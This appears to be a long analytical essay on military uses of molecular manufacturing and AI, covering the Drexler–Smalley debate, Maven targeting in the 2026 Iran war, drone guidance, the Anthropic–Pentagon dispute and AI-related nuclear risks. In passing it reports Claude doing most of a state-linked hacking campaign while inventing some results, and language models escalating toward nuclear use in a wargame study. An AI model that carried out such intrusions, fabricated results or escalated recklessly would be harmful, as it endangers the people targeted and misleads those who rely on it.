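The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping discover fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Smalley had two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a tool that places single atoms must itself be made of atoms, so not enough of its fingers can fit around the spot where the reaction happens. The second was that the atom it carries may stick to a finger instead of going where it should.

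In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, and an ordinary chemical reaction would then form the new bonds. Enzymes do something similar, as do ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins.

In response to the comparison, Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water and that life has never made steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that used enzymes therefore could not make most of what modern industry needs, he argued, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

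Drexler answered that a factory does not need water to bring its parts together. Conveyors would carry molecules to machines that pressed them together at the right place and angle, which would also keep them from reacting with anything else. Smalley agreed that a reaction would happen, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Every atom involved has to move in the right way, and pushing two molecules together controls only a few of those movements. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

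A 2004 article in The New Atlantis concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, and Smalley had indeed not proved the machines impossible. But Drexler had only calculations to show that they would work, and only experiments can settle Smalley's last objection, which was about which reactions would succeed. By Drexler's account, a National Research Council committee reached a similar view in 2006, finding that speeds and error rates could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence" and calling for experiments.

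Some physicists raise a different difficulty. The molecular machines inside cells are floppy and use the constant jostling of the water around them. Drexler's designs are closer to ordinary machinery made very small, with stiff parts that have to resist the jostling.

### Limits on runaway replication

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), who favours molecular manufacturing, tried to calculate how quickly gray goo could spread. He estimated that a machine able to live off plants and animals would need at least 70 million atoms and about 100 seconds to copy itself. At that rate, the copies of one machine could consume all life on Earth in about two hours if nothing stopped them.

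Distance and a shortage of sulphur would slow self-copying machines down. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to cover the globe. They would also need far more sulphur than living things contain, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is the most useful limit for defenders, because machines that took living matter apart and rebuilt it would release so much energy. Freitas calculated that an outbreak slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take some 20 months. A faster one would be hotter and easier to notice. He concluded that careful monitoring could detect every case he examined in time to respond, and that such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so hard to design.

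These results are more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. The month-long delay applies to a single release site. Freitas's figure drops to six hours for 10,000 sites spread evenly around the world, which would only happen deliberately. His conclusion also assumes that monitors and countermeasures already exist.

For that reason, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, opposed Joy's proposal to give up this research. They argued that a ban would fail and would hold back the responsible groups most likely to develop defences. Both claims are plausible but uncertain. If a technology needs a long, costly and coordinated effort, as Drexler says this one does, a ban might delay attackers as well.

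### Factories that do not copy themselves in the wild

In 2006 Drexler wrote that "there is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines". Further study had convinced him that they would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. He proposed a desktop factory instead, with small machines fixed in place inside it, like the equipment in an ordinary factory. It would need a supply of simple chemicals and could not gather raw materials from its surroundings.

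This change removes most of the danger of gray goo but little of the danger of an arms race. Drexler estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products, which could include more factories, in hours or less. He expected such speed because smaller parts have less distance to travel, so a moving part a million times smaller can work a million times as often.

If a factory took 12 hours to make its own weight in new factories, and they all did the same, a single 10-kilogram machine would grow to a million tonnes of them after about 27 doublings, or two weeks, provided there were enough chemicals and power. There probably would not be, and supplying them might take months, but that would still be fast enough for a short lead to matter. The arms race Gubrud predicted depends on a short doubling time, whether the machines copy themselves or are built by other desktop factories.

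### What military nanotechnology has produced

The United States started its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal research, at about the time Joy published his warning. The military's share of the funding was large from the beginning. *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2004) put it at more than a quarter, and Tahan put it at roughly 28 per cent in 2005. It stayed near 30 per cent until 2008 and later fell to about 10 per cent. The whole programme has recently shrunk too. The White House requested a record $2.2 billion in the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*, but $1.45 billion in the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*.

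None of this was a race to build assemblers. Drexler complained that the programme's founders had avoided spending any money on his idea, partly because stories about monstrous self-copying robots embarrassed them.

One of the best-known military projects is the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News' *Army selects MIT for $50 million institute to use nanomaterials* announced it in 2002 as a way to clothe and equip soldiers. Its researchers developed fibres with electronic devices inside them, and in 2017 a new manufacturing institute for such fabrics opened near the campus. MIT's *Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies* (2017) traces the new institute to this work. More recently the MIT institute has publicised impact-resistant plastics, better high-power electronics and a vaccine platform. The electronics could go into radars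 or laser weapons, but the institute's main purpose is to protect soldiers.

Some military nanotechnology is destructive, such as the "super thermites" Tahan mentions, which are mixtures of metal and oxide that burn much faster when the particles are extremely small. However, nanoscale engineering has probably affected war most through ordinary computer chips, which guide missiles and drones and have had features smaller than 100 nanometres since the early 2000s. Armed forces mostly got this technology from companies that had developed it for computers and phones.

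Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies arms control, made the most systematic forecast of nanotechnology's military uses. In a 2006 book, he expected many of them to arrive within ten to twenty years. The Bochum Verification Project's *Military Nanotechnology* lists tiny computers, robots and satellites, implants in soldiers' bodies, firearms without metal, autonomous fighting systems and new chemical and biological weapons. Altmann expected little change in nuclear weapons, according to the Foresight Institute's *Facing up to military nanotechnology*.

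When Altmann checked these dates in 2017, he found about a third roughly right and postponed the rest by five to ten years. He was often right about what armies wanted, but they did not always get it through nanotechnology. Small armed drones and swarms of small satellites, for example, have since become common in war, but apart from their chips, they owe more to better batteries, cheaper launches and mass-produced electronics than to new nanomaterials.

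Militaries funded nanotechnology early and generously, and the results have mostly been better versions of existing equipment. We can't infer from this how armies would use molecular manufacturing, because they have never had it.

### Building with single atoms by 2026

Scientists can already place single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler, a physicist at IBM, used the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone, which is a small part of the chemistry that Smalley doubted. Researchers in Australia now use a similar microscope to place phosphorus atoms in silicon as parts for quantum computers.

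These methods are far too slow for manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a needle that placed one atom every second would take more than a quadrillion years to build a gram of diamond. A million needles would still take over a billion years. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on enormous numbers of very fast machines, built by other machines.

A second approach uses molecules that assemble themselves in water. Chemists can design strands of DNA that fold into almost any small shape. In 2018 a Munich group built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing, and in 2023 researchers at New York University reported DNA machines that could build copies of themselves. These machines needed specially prepared pieces and controlled conditions, so they could not have spread outside the laboratory.

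AI has helped most with proteins. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published designs for protein rings that fit around protein axles like the parts of a motor. They turned only at random because they had no power source to drive them in one direction. Since then, the laboratory has used AI to design proteins that bend like a hinge when another molecule attaches, and in 2025 it reported new enzymes for a reaction with several steps. Designing a moving part is now much easier than when Drexler wrote.

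All these protein and DNA machines work in water and are made of soft materials, as Smalley said such machines must be. They are also the first stage of the route Drexler described in 2006, in which DNA frames would hold proteins in place while the proteins built harder and more precise machines. Nobody has shown that the later stages work. No laboratory has built a machine that makes large, atomically precise objects, let alone one that can copy itself. AI could shorten the remaining work considerably, because much of it is design and simulation, but faster design cannot help if Smalley was right that very few of the necessary reactions are reliable.

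### What a forecast about an unbuilt machine can add

Nobody has molecular manufacturing, so it is not another example of a technology that people turned to war. Drexler expected it within a few decades of 1986, and Gubrud thought it might come in the first few decades of this century. Any estimate of the present danger from their scenarios depends first on whether the machines are possible.

The scenarios are more useful for identifying what would make a new technology's early years dangerous. Gubrud wrote that most of his argument would still hold if assemblers proved unworkable, as long as AI could replace people throughout industry and war. A fully automated factory could in principle copy itself, though more slowly than an assembler could. Gubrud also noted that people had slowed the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. Two useful questions about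 any new weapon are therefore how quickly output could double without more workers, and whether rivals could notice and respond in that time.

The forecast also suggested measures that governments could take before the technology existed. Gubrud wanted a treaty against placing any destructive device in orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He also wanted states to settle who may use the oceans and space before those places became worth fighting over. He thought a complete ban on using assemblers to make weapons would be easy to dismiss as unverifiable, but that inspectors could check that no country was producing arms on a huge scale or preparing the factories to do so. He worried most that such an agreement would collapse in a crisis, so he wanted governments to adopt it in peacetime.

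## Military use of artificial intelligence

Unlike molecular manufacturing, AI already exists, and armed forces use it in war every day. Whether soldiers or civilians used it first depends on what counts as AI, because the term covers several generations of software.

Armed forces began funding AI research early. The Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, paid for the 1956 workshop that launched the field, but the US Navy funded the perceptron, a learning machine from 1958. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, became the main American sponsor in the 1960s. In the 1980s it began a ten-year, $1 billion effort to build a thinking machine. According to Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, the effort failed but still advanced AI research. During the Gulf War of 1991, American planners scheduled transport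 with an AI program called DART. DARPA claimed that the program had repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

The strong claim does better for funding than for use:

| Kind of AI | First notable civilian use | First notable military use |
|---|---|---|
| Programs built on hand-written rules | Checking computer orders, 1980 | Gulf War transport, 1990–91 |
| Large neural networks that recognise images and speech | Speech recognition on phones, 2012 | Analysis of drone video, 2017 |
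| Chatbots | ChatGPT, November 2022 | American defence agencies, 2024 |

Civilian use came before military use each time, unless AI includes any weapon that steers itself, since navies fired torpedoes that homed in on sound during the Second World War. But the gap between civilian and military use shrank from about a decade to five years and then to no more than two.

The shrinking gap reflects a change in who pays. Companies developed the neural networks of the 2010s and the chatbots of the 2020s, mostly for consumers and businesses, and more than a billion people now use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of news reports. The Pentagon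 agreement was worth at most about a quarter of one per cent of that sum. Armed forces once sponsored AI but are now minor customers. Electricity was slow to bring military gains, which suggests that AI's largest effects on war may still be far off, but its first destructive uses came without such a delay.

### Choosing targets

The best-documented military AI system is the Pentagon's Maven, which began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how Google, the first main contractor, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Google then published principles that ruled out work on weapons, a commitment it has since dropped. The data company Palantir took over Maven.

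The current version, Maven Smart System, combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites and drones, on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. Claude helps to rank them, supplies coordinates and suggests weapons, and officers can question the system in ordinary language. A commander then decides whether to strike. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users.

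The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reports in The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, about 20 people could do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks.

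If 20 people shared 1,000 targets and each worked for twelve hours, they would have about 14 minutes to check each target. That could be enough for an isolated radar station but not for a building in a town. Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war, so the estimate better fits the later weeks, when the Americans were striking 300 to 500 targets a day.

Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the American command in the region, told Bloomberg that AI screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verification. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes him calling the systems "tools, to assist human experts". A person who approves every strike may still provide little oversight, because people tend to trust a machine's answers when they come quickly and seem certain, which is known as automation bias. In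 GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026), the analyst Scott Bade says that Israeli operators in Gaza accepted their system's recommendations "pretty uncritically". Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person a program had flagged, an account the army disputed.

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. According to Money.bg, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that an American missile was probably responsible and that the coordinates were out of date. Satellite pictures showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. No public evidence shows that AI chose the target, and an old database could have caused the same mistake in any earlier war. Even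 so, the case shows a weakness of fast targeting, because software that uses outdated records produces wrong targets as quickly as right ones. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that this danger was familiar in semi-autonomous warfare.

The speed of the strikes has not won the war. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven can propose thousands of targets, but it can't predict whether destroying them will make an enemy surrender.

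### Intelligence, drones and cyber operations

According to Bade, the Pentagon uses AI mainly for maintenance, supplies and paperwork. In intelligence work, language models process intercepted conversations and reports that nobody previously had time to read. Some officials say they have issued intelligence reports that "no human hands" have touched. People still choose what intelligence to collect and whether to act on it. The reports' error rate is not public, and readers who cannot see why a model reached its conclusion will have trouble estimating it. American forces also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though its role is unclear.

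Some drones in Ukraine use AI to steer after a person has chosen the target. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video by radio, and jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres before the target. With guidance software, the pilot can mark a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it in the video and steers the drone towards it without a radio link. The pilot may then be unable to call the drone off if a civilian walks into view.

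The American company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits for drones under a Pentagon contract. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that year that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures come from people involved in the war, not from a controlled trial. If the figures are right, a unit that needed about seven drones for each hit now needs one or two.

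Weapons that pick their own targets predate the current AI boom. A survey counted 49 deployed systems with that ability in 2017, most of them built to defend ships and bases against missiles. Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. UN investigators suggested in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya without a human operator. Maas and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a drone was using its autonomous mode, since the damage looks the same either way.

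Attackers have also used AI to break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing data, while human operators chose the victims and approved the main steps. Claude also invented some results, which slowed the attackers. The campaign marks a change, because Maas and colleagues had found no evidence in 2023 that states systematically used AI in this way.

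The same skill helps defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Mythos, to organisations that wanted to find and repair flaws in their own software. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can repair it or keep it for an attack, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it has done.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

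Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a civilian supplier can limit the military use of its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions of it. Their contract allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

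In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. For example, American officials can lawfully buy or collect many scattered facts about a person, and AI could assemble such facts into a detailed picture of everyone.

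The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier set limits on Claude's use. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign enemies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

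Amodei refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war against Iran began the next day, and American forces kept using Claude in the war. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it, sent Anthropic new contract wording and said the two sides were "very close".

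Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban during an active war.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and noted that officials were still discussing the use of Mythos. Michael had accused the company of wanting to approve military operations, citing a meeting at which, he said, its leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them for exceptions to the two limits. Lin found no sign that they had sought any other role. She also said that the Pentagon was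 free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on Anthropic under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now ban any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

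The two rulings interpret different laws, so both can stand, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals judges saw a contract dispute and pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public argument about AI safety. The ban came within a day of the refusal, which supports the appeals judges' view. But Hegseth's original order also barred contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, which supports Lin's view because the department didn't need to do that if it only wanted a more compliant supplier.

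The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of military contracts but not out of the rest of the government (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

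Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the best argument for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do. This is a strong reason to change suppliers, but a weaker one for the first, much wider ban. It also does not answer Amodei's point that a lawful use can still be beyond what the software can do safely.

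The dispute did not stop the military from using AI, and neither did Google's departure in 2018. Google, OpenAI and xAI were candidates to replace Claude in Maven. The limits have lasted better, since OpenAI says that its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, and the protection depends on details such as who interprets the contract. One company's refusal delays an army by some months while it finds a substitute. If every leading supplier insisted on the same clause, the army would have to accept it, build its own models or force the companies to comply.

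### The case for military AI

Governments give three main reasons for adopting AI: speed, precision and deterrence. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI helps his staff make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells the system, describes a world of haves and have-nots in which the West must be ahead.

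The American government argued in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that AI could make attacks more precise. Better target recognition could help soldiers tell a bus from a troop carrier, and software could switch off a munition that had lost its target. A robot can also wait before it fires, because it has no life to lose. These benefits are plausible, and a drone that flies into a targeted vehicle endangers fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage.

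But AI can make each strike more precise and still increase the total harm of a war if it leads to more strikes. Suppose 4 per cent of an air force's strikes kill civilians by mistake, and AI cuts the rate to 2 per cent. If the air force makes 1,000 strikes either way, fatal mistakes fall from 40 to 20. If AI also finds enough targets for 3,000 strikes, they rise to 60. Whether this happens depends on how many targets commanders want to hit. In the Iran war they used the extra capacity, since Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq.

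According to the deterrence argument, an enemy will not attack a country that can find and destroy the enemy's forces within hours. This argument also leads armies to adopt AI because they expect rivals to do so. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years, explicitly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Rivals cannot tell from counting drones on parade how good the software is, so deterrence by AI suffers from the problem of private information that Fearon described.

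### Whether swarms could kill a million people

None of these uses has come close to causing a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for one at a million deaths within a few years across several regions of the world, and asked whether autonomous weapons could reach it. In the usual scenario, a large group of drones, called a swarm, coordinates and hunts people without human control.

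The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated the cost of a drone swarm attack. If a drone costs $100 and half of them kill one person each, 100,000 deaths require 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Doubling this for delivery gives $40 million, somewhat less than the $48.5 million cost of a single American Minuteman III missile with its warheads. By the same calculation, a million deaths would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

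Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could make enough drones for a swarm attack to cause a global catastrophe. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years. They acknowledged that a determined state could increase production, and that converting civilian factories to make weapons could make such an attack feasible. They still judged a global catastrophe from swarms unlikely in the near future, because states that want to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons and a terrorist group would struggle to prepare so large an attack unnoticed.

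Production has since grown far beyond the forecast. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, at roughly $500 each. But the war shows that Aguirre's success rate is too high for a battlefield. Ukraine says it killed or wounded some 400,000 Russian soldiers that year. Even if drones had caused all those casualties, Ukraine would have bought more than ten drones per casualty. At ten drones per death, killing a million people would take 10 million drones, which would cost about $5 billion, or $10 billion with Aguirre's allowance for delivery. Civilians in an undefended city would be easier targets than soldiers in trenches, so the true figure probably lies between Aguirre's estimate and this one.

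Money and factories are therefore weaker obstacles than they seemed in 2023, and distance is now the more serious one. Most of these drones fly no more than about 20 kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring millions of them close to the victims, in several regions, before anyone reacted. Most small drones today also need their own pilot. Better autonomy would remove that need, but longer range requires a bigger and more expensive machine.

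Distance would not be a problem for a government that already controlled the territory. Drexler feared that armies that ran themselves could lead to internal repression and genocide, and Maas and colleagues say that few researchers have studied such cases. They also think that small swarms could do disproportionate harm by spreading chemical or biological agents or damaging nuclear power stations.

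### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the more likely path from military AI to catastrophe, because AI would only need to trigger destruction that existing arsenals can cause. They identify six ways this could happen.

| Route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| AI in the launch decision | A false alarm leads to a launch that nobody checks |
| Less time to decide | Leaders rush because they expect the enemy to act at machine speed |
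| AI in supporting systems | A fault in a power grid or an intelligence network spreads to nuclear forces |
| False information | Faked evidence, perhaps from a third country, convinces leaders that an attack has begun |
| AI-assisted hacking | A government takes an intrusion into its networks for the start of a nuclear strike |
| Better tracking of nuclear forces | A first strike looks feasible to one side, or the other side fears that it does |

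The first route, fully automating nuclear launches, is the most famous and the easiest to close. The Soviet Union came close to it in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officials had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal almost automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators were still involved. No government is known to want full automation today, and American and Chinese leaders have said that people should keep control of nuclear launches.

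Human doubt is valuable in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare that even a good system's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system that would almost certainly detect one also gives a false alarm once every ten years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 per cent. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance would still be only about 9 per cent. An officer who knows this will look for other evidence. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The danger of a better system is that its users may stop doubting it while most of its alarms are still false.

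The sixth route worries strategists most, because it could work without any malfunction. If cheap autonomous vessels could follow missile submarines, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to launch early in a crisis, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike". The vessels' presence nearby could cause this fear even if they could not destroy the submarines, and so could a mistaken belief about what they can do. However, oceans are large and noisy, and a navy that suspects pursuit can change its submarines' routes or send out decoys.

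In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions some used nuclear weapons. The result is a reason for caution about relying on language models for advice in a crisis. It does not measure the risk, because the models faced no real consequences and are now out of date.

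Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI adds to the chance of nuclear war, but even a small addition would matter. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimated a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 1 per cent. If the experts are right and AI raises the risk by a fifth, to 6 per cent, the extra percentage point amounts to at least 100,000 expected deaths, far more than anyone has attributed to AI targeting so far. Observers could not detect this increase from experience, because two decades without a nuclear war would be the most likely outcome either way.

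## When states have given up or limited a usable weapon

States have sometimes chosen not to develop, deploy or use a weapon within their reach, and this restraint is the main evidence against the view that people will inevitably turn new technologies to war. Nixon, for example, had the American germ weapons destroyed, and the Biological Weapons Convention extended that policy, imperfectly, to most of the world. A few such cases are enough to refute the claim that people use every weapon they can make. How much they weaken the forecast that bioengineering or AI will be used in war depends on how common restraint is and why states choose it.

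### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI law and governance scholar Matthijs Maas, is the widest collection of cases. It describes promising technologies that governments or companies delayed, dropped or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

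Maas estimates that the whole collection has about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Some of his published examples show why. He credits treaties with ending the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the treaty against such methods opened for signature. His list of abandoned projects includes a plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals, but the United States released the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. He also counts the Pentagon's ten-year attempt to build a thinking machine, which fell short of its goals, so its cancellation is weak evidence that states will give up something that works.

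A case should count in the argument about weapons only if a state had a working weapon, or could soon have had one, and gave it up for a reason other than failure or cost. Probably far fewer than 160 cases qualify. South Africa qualifies because it built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, although its government also expected to lose power and faced fewer enemies than before.

Many entries also concern a single country. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network called OGAS, but the American ARPANET went ahead, so the decision delayed the technology only in the Soviet Union. A better test would compare when a technology first arrived anywhere with when it could have arrived.

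Maas's strongest point is that people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the proposals that nobody pursued. When a state drops a project because of its risks, later writers may assume that it could never have worked. Lists of famous inventions leave out the dishwasher because it had no role in war, and death dust because nobody fought with it. Both omissions make the military use of technology look more inevitable than it is.

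Nobody knows how many weapons states could have built, so Maas's list can't show what share they gave up. The research group AI Impacts keeps a similar list and labels nanotechnology and airships as plausible cases it has not investigated. Nanotechnology is hard to count as a weapon states gave up, because no government has had the chance to refuse Drexler's assemblers.

### What makes a limit hold

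Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They count an attempt as successful only if it restrained what states developed, deployed or did, whether it was a treaty or an unspoken understanding.

In their account, success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make one work. Wanting it depends mostly on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems, through the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians or the threat to stability. Making it work depends on four things:

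- a clear line between what the rule permits and what it forbids
- the practical ability of armed forces to obey it in war
- some way to check that others are obeying it
- the number of states that have to agree

Earlier agreements help too. The 1997 ban on landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier, for example.

Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on how useful it is. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. States do sometimes give up useful weapons, however. Gas has some value even if it kills nobody, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which restrict breathing and vision and make it harder to aim.

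| Limit | Main influence on the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930s | A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its protection | Failed |
| Limits on bombing cities, from 1899 | Crews could not hit military targets alone | Failed |
| Ban on using gas, 1925 | Simple rule, fear of reprisal | Mostly held between well-armed enemies |
| Ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | Few states could put them there | Has held so far |
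| Limits on missile defences, 1972 | Only two states had to agree | Held until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Narrow rule, other weapons available | Has held so far |

The method behind this comparison can't rule out hindsight bias. People judging how useful a weapon was already know whether states gave it up, and may rate an abandoned weapon as less useful for that reason. To avoid this, researchers could ask military experts to rate new weapons now and compare the ratings with what states do over the next few decades.

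### Blinding lasers and the bombing of cities

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could damage eyesight at long range. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch later campaigned for a ban. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a laser for export, and the United States was developing one mounted on a rifle. That October, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser the same month.

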